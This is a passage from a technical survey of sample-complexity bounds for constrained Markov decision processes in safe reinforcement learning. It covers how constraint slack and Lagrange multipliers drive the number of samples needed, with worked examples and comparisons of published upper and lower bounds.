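- 1/(dζ) divided by T is at most ε when T ≥ 1/(εdζ).

Average regret shrinks as 1/√T, so the factor of 1/ζ in the regret becomes 1/ζ² in the number of episodes needed. With ε = 0.05, the first condition requires 40,000 episodes for ζ = 0.1 and four million for ζ = 0.01. The earlier calculation for a violation tolerance of zero gave the same numbers.

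The baseline margin d increases the order of the required number of episodes only when d is smaller than εζ. For ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, this threshold is 0.005, so a baseline margin of 0.001 would raise the requirement from 40,000 to 200,000 episodes.

The conversion also connects the lower bounds on regret and sample complexity. If an algorithm could satisfy the constraint in every episode with regret growing much slower than √T/ζ, averaging its policies would meet the strict standard with far fewer than 1/(ε²ζ²) samples. Apart from the difference between discounted and fixed-length problems, this would contradict the lower bound that Vaswani and colleagues proved for learners with a simulator. The reverse argument generally fails, because regret includes reward lost while collecting data, even if the final policy is excellent.

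The boundary at √T violations also has a counterpart in the simulator setting. On a scale where H = 1, the number of samples needed stops rising once the violation tolerance τ falls below about εζ. If average regret is ε = 1/(ζ√T), this crossover is at 1/√T, the average violation per episode when the total is √T. A learner whose total violation grows more slowly than √T is therefore below the crossover and needs as many samples as strict feasibility requires.

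The 1/(dζ) term has no such counterpart, because a learner with a simulator can try unsafe actions without harming anyone. In problems C and D, it can collect the 14 observations directly instead of spreading them over 700 episodes in which it mostly plays the baseline. A simulator therefore avoids the extra sampling that a weak baseline requires, but not the extra sampling that small slack requires in the worst case.

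## Which problems with small slack are really hard

Two problems with the same slack can need very different numbers of samples. The reward that a learner loses by tightening the constraint depends on the multiplier λ*, and the slack ζ only guarantees that λ* is at most H/ζ. Problems where λ* is close to H/ζ are as hard as the lower bounds suggest. Problems where λ* is much smaller can be much easier, although the learner still has to find a policy that certainly satisfies the constraint, which takes many samples when slack is small.

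### The same slack with different multipliers

In the earlier two-action example, the tempting action missed the limit by ζ, exactly as much as the safe action cleared it. Now suppose the tempting action misses by x instead. It has reward H and constraint value b − x, while the safe action has reward 0 and constraint value b + ζ, so the slack is still ζ. The best policy plays the tempting action with probability ζ/(x + ζ). Moving one unit of probability to the safe action gains x + ζ in constraint value and costs H in reward, so

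λ* = H/(x + ζ).

This is close to the ceiling of H/ζ only if x is small too.

When H = 1, b = 0.9, ζ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the learner can tighten the constraint by up to ε/λ*, ignoring constant factors, and it has to estimate constraint values to that accuracy. If x = 0.1, the multiplier is 5 and the permitted tightening is 0.01, which takes about 10,000 samples. If x = 0.9, the multiplier is 1 and the permitted tightening is 0.05, which takes about 400. The learner needs at least that many to estimate rewards anyway, so the constraint doesn't raise the order of the sample requirement.

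A better algorithm couldn't remove this difference. Suppose the safe action's constraint value is either b + ζ or b + ζ − e, and the learner can't tell which. It has to plan for the lower value, so if the higher one is true, it plays the safe action too often. The loss reaches 0.05 at e ≈ 0.018 when x = 0.1, but only at e ≈ 0.053 when x = 0.9. Distinguishing the two values takes on the order of 1/e² samples, or about 3,000 when x = 0.1 and 360 when x = 0.9.

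In Vaswani and colleagues' hard family, x is of the same order as ζ, which keeps the multiplier near its ceiling. In the numerical version, the ordinary loops missed the limit by 1. If they missed it by 20 instead, the slack would still be 1, but the best mixtures would earn 2.38, 2.40 and 2.42 rather than 25.0, 27.3 and 30.0. Those rewards differ by at most 0.04, so a learner with a permitted error of 1 could pick any loop without sampling.

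The same reasoning applies to any CMDP. A problem with small slack is hard if the best feasible policy earns much more reward than the safest one. If the safest policy earns within ε of the best feasible policy, the learner can return the safest policy. This happens in the two-action example with x = 0.9 and ζ = 0.01, where the best feasible policy earns only 0.011.

The multiplier at the original threshold can also underestimate the reward lost by tightening the constraint, because the trade-off may become steeper as the constraint tightens. For example, suppose the problem with x = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1 also has a third action, with reward 0.9 and constraint value b + 0.001. The best policy now plays this action almost all the time, and λ* is only 0.11. But if the constraint is tightened by 0.01, the agent must play the safe action 9% of the time, and the reward falls from 0.90 to 0.82. Multiplying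 λ* by 0.01 gives a predicted loss of only 0.001. The relevant multiplier is the one for the tightened problem, which the earlier bound 2Δλ* uses.

### What it costs to find a safe policy

When the multiplier λ* is small, the permitted tightening ε/λ* can be larger than the slack ζ. No policy satisfies a constraint tightened by more than ζ, so the learner needs an accuracy of about min(ε/λ*, ζ). The table shows this for the two-action example with H = 1 and ε = 0.05.

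| Slack ζ | Shortfall x | λ* | ε/λ* | Accuracy needed | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 50 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.046 | 0.01 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 500 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 100,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 1,000,000 |

With x = 0.9, the safe action is good enough in both cases, and the learner needs samples only to confirm that the action is safe. A learner that knew this in advance would need no samples. But in the hard family, knowing the safest policy doesn't help.

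The proof by Vaswani and colleagues gives a similar split for CMDPs. Its bound on the reward loss contains 2Δλ* until they replace λ* with its ceiling, and the tightening Δ has to stay below ζ/2. Keeping λ* in the formula gives a total of about

SA·H³ · (max(1, λ*)²/ε² + 1/ζ²)

samples, where λ* is the multiplier of the tightened problem. For the crowded warehouse, with slack 0.05, the worst-case formula gave 4 trillion samples. If the multiplier there is at most 1, this one gives 500 million, of which 400 million are for finding a safe policy.

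The learner can benefit without knowing the multiplier. After each batch of samples, it can work out the accuracy e of its constraint estimates and solve the estimated problem twice, with the limits b + e and b − e. The solution for b + e is safe, and the estimated reward for b − e is at least as high as the true optimum's, apart from errors in the reward estimates. Once the estimated rewards of the two solutions differ by less than about ε/2, the learner can return the policy for b + e. Until then, it keeps doubling the number of samples. This stopping rule follows from the same inequalities, but it isn't a theorem from the paper.

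The term SA·H³/ζ² is also the approximate number of samples that Vaswani and colleagues' procedure needs to estimate the slack. The procedure stops when the highest estimated constraint value is far enough above or below b, so it can also show that no policy satisfies the constraint. If the best policy falls short of b by g, detecting this takes about H³/g² samples per state-action pair. If the slack is exactly zero, the procedure is likely never to stop.

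### Lower bounds for testing feasibility

In general, no method can avoid needing a number of samples that scales with 1/ζ². *Testing the Feasibility of Linear Programs with Bandit Feedback* (Gangrade, Saligrama and colleagues, 2024) studies how to test whether any action satisfies all the constraints. Each action is a point in n-dimensional space and has one score per constraint, which depends linearly on the action. An action satisfies the constraints if none of its scores is negative. The tester observes noisy scores for the actions it tries. The relevant margin is the highest value that any action's lowest score can reach. When this margin is positive, it is the slack.

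Suppose the tester already knows which action is best and that its score is either +ζ or −ζ. With noise of standard deviation 1, determining the sign still takes on the order of log(1/δ)/ζ² observations. The tester usually has to find the best action too, and Gangrade and colleagues prove that this can take on the order of n/ζ² observations. In their hard problems, one of n basic actions has score ζ and the others have slightly negative scores, so the tester has to search through all of them. At δ = 0.05, the constant in the bound is only about 0.009, so the bound is more useful for showing how the number of observations scales with n and ζ than for planning an experiment.

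The factor n is missing from earlier theoretical results because they hold the problem fixed and let δ shrink to zero. In that limit, confirming one good action takes about 2·log(1/δ)/ζ² observations, which eventually far exceeds the number needed to find it. If no action is feasible, the tester has to show that each one fails, so the required observations add up over the actions even in this limit.

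A learner that knows the problem is feasible can skip the test, but it still has to find a feasible policy. Any method that finds one could also be used to test feasibility, by sampling the policy it returns about 1/ζ² more times, ignoring logarithmic factors. Since testing takes on the order of n/ζ² samples in the worst case, finding the policy must too when n is large. MA-OPS needs a similar number of samples to find a safer baseline, and it must also stay within the limit while searching.

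Gangrade and colleagues also give a test that needs about n²/ζ² observations. In each round, it tries the action whose lowest constraint score could be highest given the data so far, and adds the observed score for the constraint that looks worst to a running total. If the problem is feasible, this total grows by about ζ per round, while noise and poor choices of action contribute only about n√t after t rounds. The sign of the total therefore becomes clear after about n²/ζ² rounds. The number of constraints affects this bound only logarithmically.

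Testing feasibility can take far fewer samples than finding the best policy. In Gangrade and colleagues' example, a manager wants as much work done as possible while keeping the quality score above a required level. The slack depends on the best workers, who may clear the level easily, so testing feasibility can be quick. But the optimal team may include workers close to the level, and the closer a worker is to it, the longer it takes to check whether that worker meets it.

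### Faster rates for a fixed problem

The worst-case lower bounds allow the hard problem to change with ε. An instance-dependent analysis instead fixes the problem and examines how the number of samples grows as ε shrinks. *Achieving Õ(1/ε) Sample Complexity for Constrained Markov Decision Process* (Jiang and Ye, 2024) proves that this number can grow as 1/ε rather than 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors. The learner has a simulator, doesn't know the rewards or costs in advance, and may violate each constraint by up to ε.

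They write the CMDP as a linear programme, whose feasible solutions form a region with flat sides and corners. Policies can be arbitrarily close to the optimum, so there is no gap between the best policy and the next best. But there are finitely many corners, at least one of which is optimal, so there is a gap between the optimal corners and the rest. Jiang and Ye's algorithm uses this in two stages:

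1. It finds an optimal corner. It removes one state-action pair at a time and solves the estimated problem again. If the best reward barely changes, it leaves the pair out. It then removes unnecessary constraints in a similar way.
2. It calculates how often to use the remaining pairs by solving a set of linear equations. It repeats this in every round with an updated budget. If the samples so far have used too much of a resource, the later rounds aim to use less.

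Averaging the solutions without the updates would leave an error of order 1/√N after N rounds, and the updates reduce it to about log N/N.

This error is an average over all the data sets the learner might have drawn, so the guarantee is weaker than the relaxed standard used so far. In the two-action problem with x = ζ = 0.1, suppose the learner is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate the safe action's constraint value by 0.02. Its policy then misses the limit by 0.009 or clears it by 0.011, so the average margin is only 0.001. Halving the estimation error halves the error on each data set but divides the average by four. The average can therefore shrink as 1/N while the error on a typical data set shrinks only as 1/√N.

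A learner that has to succeed on its own data set with high probability can't achieve the 1/ε rate in this example, even under the relaxed standard. For small ε, no policy is acceptable both before and after the safe action's constraint value is lowered by 2.5ε, so the learner has to detect the change, which takes on the order of 1/ε² samples.

The constants in Jiang and Ye's bound also explain why it doesn't contradict the worst-case results. The bound divides by the square of the reward gap, which is the reward lost by leaving the optimal corner. In the hard problems this gap is of order ε, so the bound grows at least as fast as 1/ε³. For a fixed problem the gap is constant, and the 1/ε rate holds once ε is small enough.

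Slack appears in these constants too. Jiang and Ye assume that every state has an action that uses no resources. A policy that always takes such an action leaves every budget untouched, so the slack equals the smallest budget, and their bound divides by the square of that budget. For one state and H = 1, leaving out logarithms and the size of the problem, the bound is

1/(ε · ζ² · ξ · σ · min(σ², g²)).

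Here g is the smaller of two gaps, one for removing actions and one for removing constraints, and ξ is the smallest nonzero probability that the optimal policy assigns to any action. The matrix in the second stage has smallest absolute eigenvalue σ, which limits how large the multiplier can be. In the two-action example with b = 0.9 and ζ = 0.1, the safe action has zero cost, so the assumption holds. If the tempting action comes first in the matrix, σ equals x + ζ, which is 1/λ*.

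| Shortfall x | λ* | σ | ξ | g | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25,000/ε |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100,000/ε |

The bound is four times as large for the problem with the smaller multiplier, so its constants don't reliably show which problem is harder. The constants also grow as 1/ζ⁵, whether x shrinks along with ζ or stays at 0.9. Vaswani and colleagues' bound for the relaxed standard doesn't depend on ζ. With x = 0.1, the 1/ε bound is smaller than 1/ε² only when ε is below 0.00004, and even then it gives only the weaker guarantee.

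### Choosing the right actions to mix

*Pure Exploration in Bandits with Linear Constraints* (2023) studies a related problem, in which a learner has to identify the best mixture of actions and the reward it earns along the way doesn't matter. The learner knows the constraints and only has to learn the rewards, so it doesn't need to tighten the constraints. The paper gives a lower bound on the number of samples needed, which depends on how close the true rewards are to rewards that would make a different mixture optimal. Constraints can make the problem easier or harder. For instance, a constraint that rules out the closest competing mixture makes the best one easier to identify.

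Das and Basu (2024), in *Learning to Explore with Lagrangians for Bandits under Unknown Constraints*, study learners that must estimate the constraints too. They give an example with three actions that earn 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The best policy always plays the first action and sits exactly on the boundary of one constraint. A change of 0.005 in that constraint shifts the optimal policy and raises the number of samples needed to the order of 40,000. If the change makes the first action slightly violate the constraint, the best policy plays the second action about 1.6% of the time, which lowers the reward by only 0.003.

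The slack in this example is 0.1 and the multiplier is about 0.67, so neither explains the difficulty. The problem is hard because it demands the exact optimum, and a tiny change in the constraint alters which actions the optimum uses. Das and Basu therefore accept any feasible policy whose reward is within a fixed tolerance of the best. They also assume positive slack. For one of their algorithms, the bound is 1 + s times the corresponding bound for known constraints, where s is the ratio of the largest constraint slack to the smallest. A constraint with much less slack than the others therefore raises the bound. These comparisons hold for a fixed problem as the failure probability shrinks to zero, so they don't show how the number of samples needed grows as the slack shrinks from one problem to the next.

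*Pure Exploration for Constrained Best Mixed Arm Identification with a Fixed Budget* (Tang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm that identifies only which actions the best mixture uses. At each step, the algorithm scores every remaining action by the best estimated reward of any feasible corner solution that includes it, then drops the action with the lowest score. The probability of a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of samples, at a rate that depends on the gaps in the problem. Tang and colleagues assume that the optimum is unique and that small changes in the costs don't alter which actions the optimum uses. These assumptions exclude cases like Das and Basu's example.

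Under the strict standard, fine-tuning the mixing probabilities can take most of the samples, although they remark that it is easy once the learner knows which actions to use. In the two-action problem with x = ζ = 0.1, even a learner that knows from the start that the best policy mixes both actions needs about 10,000 samples to find a mixture that is safe and within 0.05 of the best reward.

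## Long-run averages, online exploration, several constraints, and function approximation

The factor of 1/ζ² appears in discounted problems with a simulator, a single constraint and a finite table of states. Lower bounds show that strict feasibility can also require it for long-run averages, for learning from episodes, for several constraints at once, and for models that describe states by features.

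The table ignores constants and logarithmic factors. m is the number of constraints, dim is the number of features, and B and span measure how slowly an average-reward problem approaches its long-run behavior. The second row is in episodes of H steps, and the others are in simulator samples.

| Setting | Enough if violations up to ε are allowed | Enough for no violation | Necessary for no violation |
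|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run average | SA(B + span)/ε² | SA(B + span)/(ε²ζ²) | SA·span/(ε²ζ²) |
| Online episodes | SA·H³/ε² | SA·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) | SA·H⁴/(ε²ζ²) |
| m constraints | m·SA·H³/ε² | m·SA·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) | SA·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) |
| Linear features | dim²·H⁴/ε² | dim²·H⁶/(ε²ζ²) | dim²·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) |

### Long-run averages

If a warehouse robot runs for years, its operator has no obvious reason to value today's deliveries above next month's. The average-reward version of the problem evaluates a policy by its long-run average reward and constraint reward per step. Both averages lie between 0 and 1, so the slack is already normalised.

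Without a horizon, the difficulty depends on how long the effects of a bad start last. The bias of a state is the total reward an agent gains or loses, relative to the long-run average, by starting there. The span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. If a robot that starts behind a blocked aisle earns 50 less in total than one that starts in an open aisle, the span is at least 50. The transient time B is the longest expected time that any policy takes to reach the states it keeps revisiting.

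*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* proves the upper bounds in the table by solving a discounted problem. A policy's discounted value, divided by the effective horizon H, differs from its long-run average by at most span/H. The strict standard requires any error in the constraint value, including this difference, to be of order εζ, so the horizon must be very long. With B + span = 50, ε = 0.05 and ζ = 0.1, the paper's choice of discount factor gives a horizon of 1.28 million steps.

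Putting that horizon into the discounted bound would give SA(B + span)/(ε³ζ³), which has an extra power of both ε and ζ. The proof avoids these extra powers by using the variance of the values. In the general discounted bound, the squared estimation error of a normalised value is about H/N for N samples per state-action pair. The paper assumes a condition on the variance under which this error is only about (B + span)/N. The condition must hold for every deterministic policy, and the learner must know bounds on B, the span and the slack.

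As in the discounted case, the learner returns a mixture of policies. The consequences are more serious here because a robot that draws an unsafe policy from the mixture follows it for as long as it runs.

The earlier restriction to certain algorithms applies only to the part of the lower bound that involves B. For the span, the paper uses a separate family of hard instances, and the resulting bound also applies to learners that choose each sample adaptively.

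In this family, a routing tree leads to many two-state loops. The agent earns a reward of 1 and a constraint reward of 1 for each step in a loop's working state, and nothing in its idle state. The agent's action in the working state determines how often it moves to the idle state. A separate safe option has a high constraint value but no reward.

Suppose the agent leaves the idle state with probability 0.01 per step, the required constraint value is 0.51, and the safe option provides 0.52, so ζ = 0.01. The last column gives the reward of the best mixture of each action with the safe option.

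| Action | Probability of becoming idle | Share of time working | Reward of the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.01004 | 49.9% | 0.238 |
| Baseline | 0.01000 | 50.0% | 0.250 |
| Special | 0.00996 | 50.1% | 0.264 |

A difference of 0.001 in the share of time spent working changes the best reward by about 0.013. If a special action exists, a learner that may lose at most 0.004 in reward must give that action more than two-thirds of the probability it assigns to loops.

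A policy can give at most one action a probability above two-thirds, so when no action is special, the learner can favour at most a few candidates with probability above 1/4. It must favour each of the other candidates with probability at least 3/4 in the problem where that candidate is special. To differ this much between the two problems, the learner needs about 1.7 million samples of the candidate on average. Summing over the candidates gives SA·span/(ε²ζ²).

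In this family, B is at most of the same order as the span, so the upper and lower bounds match, which settles the power of ζ.

The part of the bound that involves B is weaker. Its hard problem has six relevant states. In one of them, most actions keep the agent waiting for B steps on average and then send it to a good or a bad final state with nearly equal probability. A special action makes the good state slightly more likely. On average, the agent exits in only one sample out of B, so estimating these probabilities to within order εζ takes about B/(ε²ζ²) samples of each action.

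The other S − 6 states are unreachable. They contribute the factor S only because the theorem covers learners that must sample every state-action pair equally often. An adaptive learner could ignore them, so this construction would give it a lower bound of only A·B/(ε²ζ²). The paper doesn't extend the construction to adaptive learners, but putting a copy of the contested state at each leaf of a routing tree would restore the factor S for them. The copies can share the same final states without changing the comparison of policies.

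### Learning from episodes

An agent without a simulator can sample a state only by reaching it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies such an agent over episodes of H steps, with transition probabilities that may differ from step to step. The agent may break the constraint while it learns, but the policy it finally returns must satisfy the constraint. This is easier than staying safe in every episode, and the agent doesn't need a safe policy to start from.

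Before each episode, the agent builds a model from its data, adds a bonus to the rewards of rarely tried actions and subtracts one from their costs. It then solves the model by primal-dual updates, with a limit that is stricter than the real one by Δ. Ignoring the solver's error, Liu, Li and Yang prove these bounds over K episodes:

- regret ≤ √(SA·H³K) + (ΔH/ζ)·K
- total violation ≤ √(SA·H³K) − ΔK

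The √(SA·H³K) terms come from exploration. In the second bound, the stricter limit gradually pays for the violations that exploration causes. It has paid for all of them once K reaches SA·H³/Δ². The first bound allows an average reward loss of ε only if Δ is at most of order εζ/H. Combining the two conditions gives

K ≈ SA·H⁵/(ε²ζ²).

If violations up to ε are allowed, the agent loosens the limit instead, and SA·H³/ε² episodes are enough.

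The violation total is signed, so the returned mixture of the policies from all K episodes satisfies the constraint only on average. If Δ is just large enough to bring the total to zero, the regret bound is of order (H/ζ)·√(SA·H³K), with the same factor of 1/ζ as the regret of a learner that must be safe in every episode. Allowing unsafe exploration therefore doesn't remove the factor if the violations must cancel out by the end. The lower bound on regret described earlier also applies to signed totals.

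The main technical difficulty is that the agent uses the same data to estimate the model and to choose its policy. In an unconstrained problem, an agent can plan backwards from the last step, so its values for later steps don't depend on its transition estimates for the current one. With a constraint on the whole episode, those values do depend on the current step's estimates, because the best policy at each step depends on the entire model. Earlier constrained algorithms therefore bounded the error for every possible next state separately, which raised their regret bounds by a factor of √S.

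Liu, Li and Yang restore the separation by fixing the multiplier. For any fixed value, optimizing the combined objective is an ordinary problem that the agent can solve backwards from the last step, and rounding the multiplier to a grid leaves only a limited number of such problems. The agent also updates its model only when its visits to some state-action pair at some step have doubled, which limits how many different data histories the proof has to cover.

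The simulator lower bound for strict feasibility also applies to online algorithms, because a learner with a simulator can generate whole episodes and so run any online algorithm. If an online algorithm could meet the strict standard with fewer samples than the bound requires, the simulator learner could too, which would contradict the bound. An episodic algorithm can handle the discounted hard problems if episodes stop after a few multiples of H steps and rewards shrink by the discount factor at each step. Cutting off the remaining constraint rewards is safe because they are never negative.

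This argument establishes the factor of 1/ζ² but not the power of H. The simulator bound counts single transitions, and an episode contains H of them, so a lower bound of SA·H⁵/(ε²ζ²) samples gives only SA·H⁴/(ε²ζ²) episodes. In the crowded warehouse from earlier, with H = 10, the lower bound is 400 billion episodes, ignoring constants, while the upper bound is 4 trillion. Liu, Li and Yang treat the two counts as the same and conclude that their result is optimal.

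The upper bound may well have the right power of H. When transition probabilities differ from step to step, the agent has to learn H times as many of them, and the discounted hard family doesn't include this difficulty. The known lower bound for unconstrained episodic problems does, and it is SA·H³/ε² episodes, or SA·H⁴/ε² samples, one factor of H above the discounted benchmark. A constrained hard family with step-dependent transitions would probably give the constrained lower bound the missing factor of H.

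### Several constraints

With m constraints, each with its own constraint reward cᵢ and threshold bᵢ, the slack is the worst margin of the policy whose worst margin is largest:

ζ = max over π of min over i of (V_cᵢ(π) − bᵢ).

A single policy must achieve this margin on every constraint at once. Suppose a patrol robot must spend at least 45% of its discounted time in each of two rooms. With only one requirement, the robot could spend all its time in that room and exceed the threshold by 55 percentage points. With both, it does best by splitting its time equally, which leaves a margin of 5 points in each room. The normalised slack falls from 0.55 to 0.05, and the worst-case penalty of (H/ζ)² rises from about 3 to 400.

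Liu, Li and Yang leave several constraints to future work, but the simulator analysis extends in a few lines. The extension here is not a published theorem. Let λᵢ* be the multiplier of constraint i. The safest policy π_c clears every threshold by at least ζ, so the earlier Lagrangian argument gives

V_r* ≥ V_r(π_c) + ζ·(λ₁* + … + λ_m*).

The multipliers therefore add up to at most H/ζ. Tightening every constraint by Δ lowers the optimal value by at most 2Δ times the sum of the multipliers, and so by at most 2ΔH/ζ, the same limit as for one constraint. The learner still needs to estimate each constraint value to an accuracy of order εζ/H, and it can use the same samples for all of them.

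The bound requires extra samples because its proof has to cover a grid of multipliers. If each multiplier has G grid points, m multipliers have Gᵐ combinations. The logarithm of that number is m log G, compared with log G for one multiplier, which raises the sample bound by a factor of about m.

The lower bound for one constraint still applies with m constraints, because adding m − 1 constraints that every policy satisfies by a wide margin changes neither the slack nor the difficulty of the hard problems. The factor of 1/ζ² is therefore settled for several constraints, but whether the factor of m is necessary remains open. Gangrade and colleagues' feasibility test depends only logarithmically on the number of constraints, so the factor of m may come from the grid argument rather than from the problem.

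### Linear models

A table of transition probabilities is impractical when there are millions of states. In a linear model, the learner describes each state-action pair by a known list of numbers, called features, and dim is the number of features. The reward, the constraint reward and the probability of each next state are all weighted sums of these features. The weights for the transition probabilities are unknown, but they are the same for every pair, so samples of one pair give information about others.

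Liu, Yang and Vaswani choose roughly dim state-action pairs whose features cover all the relevant directions, and sample only those. Extrapolating to other pairs increases the error by a factor of at most about √dim. With N samples per chosen pair, policy values are accurate to within about H²·√(dim/N). An accuracy of ε therefore takes dim·H⁴/ε² samples per pair, or dim²·H⁴/ε² in total. The strict standard requires an accuracy of εζ/H instead, which gives

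dim²·H⁶/(ε²ζ²).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states, but using features doesn't always reduce the data needed. This bound is smaller than the tabular one only when dim²·H is less than SA. With 20 features and H = 10, that means more than 4,000 state-action pairs.

The proof of the upper bound needs a small repair. Its concentration steps treat the multiplier and the policy being evaluated as fixed before sampling, but both depend on the stored data. Rounding the multiplier to a grid and evaluating policies on a separate set of samples would fix this, though it would worsen the bound by a constant and a logarithmic factor.

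**Conjecture or theorem?** Liu, Yang and Vaswani only conjecture that the dependence on dim, ε and ζ is tight. Liu (2025), in *Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Linear Function Approximation*, a master's thesis based on the same work, proves it with a lower bound of

dim²·H⁵/(ε²ζ²).

The theorem is the version that stands. The thesis's introduction still repeats the conjecture, just before it lists the lower bound among the contributions.

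The ζ part of the conjecture was already known. Any tabular problem becomes linear if each state-action pair has its own feature, which gives dim = SA. The tabular lower bound then becomes dim·H⁵/(ε²ζ²), which includes the factor of 1/ζ². The thesis adds the second factor of dim.

Its proof reduces the constrained problem to an unconstrained one. The agent first chooses between a safe state and a loop. In the loop, each action is a list of dim − 5 plus and minus signs, and the more signs match a hidden list, the more likely the agent is to stay. Since staying raises both the reward and the constraint value, the learner has to identify the hidden signs.

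In an example with γ = 0.99, ten hidden signs, a required constraint value of 25 and ζ = 0.02, suppose a perfect match raises the staying probability from 0.99 to 0.9901. The best loop then falls 0.02 short of the required value, and the agent can enter it half the time and earn 25.0. With three wrong signs, the loop's reward value drops by only 0.15, but its constraint value falls 0.095 short. The agent can then enter the loop only 17% of the time and earns 8.7.

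In general, a policy that is within ε of the constrained optimum must be within order εζ/H of the best reward inside the loop. Finding such a policy is an unconstrained linear problem, and Weisz and colleagues proved in 2022 that solving it to accuracy α can take dim²·H³/α² samples. Setting α to order εζ/H gives the theorem.

The square of dim arises because each hidden sign has only a small effect. If there are n signs and a perfect match raises the staying probability by x, one wrong sign lowers it by 2x/n. The information in a sample is proportional to the square of this difference, so learning any one sign takes a number of samples proportional to n², and the same samples can be used to learn all the signs.

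The proof has two slips, neither of which affects the rate. It loses a factor of 2 in one inequality, and its stated range for the threshold b, from H/2 to H, can require constraint rewards above 1 per step. Setting b to about H/4, as in the example, keeps them between 0 and 1.

The upper and lower bounds for the strict standard now differ by only one factor of H. The same gap exists when small violations are allowed, since Liu gives a lower bound of dim²·H³/ε² for unconstrained linear problems. A known method for unconstrained problems closes this gap, but it would need new samples each time the multiplier changes, as explained earlier.

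Liu also compares these results with bounds for other ways of learning linear constrained problems. Converting an online regret bound from 2022 gives the same powers of ε, ζ and H but a factor of dim³ instead of dim². A 2024 bound for learning from a fixed data set also grows as 1/ζ², even though it allows small violations. The simulator bound shows that the linear model itself doesn't require that dependence. But learning from a fixed data set is harder because the learner can't choose its samples, so the factor may be unavoidable there.

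### Low-rank models

A low-rank model has the same structure as a linear one, except that the learner has to find the features from data. For this setting, Liu, Xiong and colleagues proved bounds on the regret and the total violation that both have a factor of 1/ζ.

The factor in the low-rank bounds probably isn't inherent in the problem if the total violation is allowed to grow at least as fast as √T. The known lower bounds require a factor of 1/ζ in the regret only when the violation must grow more slowly than √T. Primal-dual proofs also usually produce factors of this kind.

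The optimistic methods that avoid dependence on slack in tabular problems suggest a way to remove it under function approximation too, since their argument doesn't require a table of states. The set of plausible models would contain every combination of features and transition probabilities consistent with the data, and the learner would choose its policy from that set as before. Regret and violation would then depend on how quickly the models' predictions improve, not on the slack.

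Its weakness is that searching over all plausible features is much harder computationally than solving the linear programme used in the tabular case. A practical algorithm may therefore still need a multiplier and have 1/ζ in its bound.

If the total violation must grow more slowly than √T, the factor of 1/ζ in the regret cannot be removed. The hard bandit problems described earlier have one state and three actions, so they are also low-rank problems, and their lower bound of order √T/ζ applies even to a learner that knows the features.

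## Very small failure budgets and constraints with no slack

Safety limits often take the form "fail in at most a fraction p of episodes". Even a policy that never fails meets the limit by a margin of only p, so the slack ζ cannot exceed p. For p = 10⁻⁴, the worst-case penalty of (H/ζ)² is at least 100 million. That figure may be far too high, because it allows for outcomes that vary much more than rare failures do. In a simple problem with rare failures, the number of trials needed is about p times the general bound.

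### Why rare failures are easier to measure

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in each episode. The fast action earns a reward of 1 and fails with probability p + ζ. The safe action earns nothing and fails with probability p − ζ. The best policy plays each action half the time, which puts the failure rate at exactly p and earns 0.5.

With H = 1, the general bound is about 1/(ε²ζ²) trials of each action. For p = 10⁻⁴, ζ = p/2 and ε = 0.1, that is 40 billion. The calculation below reduces it to about

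p/(ε²ζ²),

or 4 million. This result is not a published theorem, and it ignores constants and logarithmic factors.

This many trials are enough because the learner only needs to estimate both failure rates to within about εζ. As in the earlier two-action example, a learner that must satisfy the constraint can keep its reward loss within ε by estimating constraint values to within about εζ/H, and here H = 1.

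An outcome that is a failure with probability q has variance q(1 − q). For small q, the average of n outcomes is therefore off by about √(q/n), whereas the general bound allows for an error of about √(1/n). Setting √(p/n) equal to εζ gives n = p/(ε²ζ²). Bernstein's inequality, an error bound that accounts for variance, adds a second error term of order 1/n, which is negligible here.

Vaswani and colleagues use Bernstein's inequality for individual transitions. But their final error bound depends on the largest possible constraint reward rather than on the variance, so it stays the same no matter how rare failures are.

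**Why this many trials are necessary.** Suppose the fast action fails with probability either p + ζ or p + ζ + e, and the learner can't tell which. The slack is ζ in both cases. If the failure rate is the higher one, a safe policy can play the fast action at most ζ/(2ζ + e) of the time. If it is the lower one, a policy within ε of the best must play the fast action at least 1/2 − ε of the time. No policy can meet both requirements if e exceeds 4εζ/(1 − 2ε), which is p/4 in the example.

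The learner therefore has to distinguish a failure rate of 1.5 in 10,000 from one just above 1.75 in 10,000. Each trial of the fast action supplies about 1.9 millionths of a unit of information, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence as before. A 5% error probability requires 2.65 units, or about 1.4 million trials. In general, e is of order εζ and each trial supplies information of order e²/p, so the number of trials required is of order p/(ε²ζ²). If both failure rates were near one half, detecting the same difference would take about two billion trials.

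The formula multiplies the number of failures the learner needs to see, on the order of (p/(εζ))² or 400 in the example, by the roughly 1/p trials it waits for each. Over 4 million trials, the fast action fails about 600 times at the lower rate and 700 times at the higher one, and chance changes the count by only about 25. If the slack stays at half the limit, making the limit ten times stricter requires ten times as many trials, whereas the general bound would grow a hundredfold.

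### The published lower bound doesn't cover this case

The hard family behind the lower bound for strict feasibility keeps the threshold b well below its maximum of H. An ordinary loop in that family has reward value H/c₁, where c₁ is a fixed constant greater than 1. Since a step's constraint reward can't exceed 1, the loop's constraint value b − x can't exceed H/c₁ either, so

b ≤ H/c₁ + x.

In the earlier numerical example, H = 100, c₁ = 2 and x = 1, so b could be at most 51. A failure limit of one in 10,000 corresponds to b = 99.99.

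Letting c₁ approach 1 brings b close to H, provided the routing steps also earn constraint rewards. But the agent then leaves a loop with probability of order p/H per step, rather than 1/H. Rarer exits vary less by chance, so each sample does more to distinguish the loops. By the same likelihood argument, the lower bound becomes

SA·p·H⁵/(ε²ζ²),

which is smaller by a factor of p. This adaptation is only a sketch, and it doesn't show that an algorithm can achieve the lower number on every constrained Markov decision process. A proof of that would have to control the error for policies chosen from the data, using the variance of failures instead of their largest possible size.

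### Certifying a failure rate

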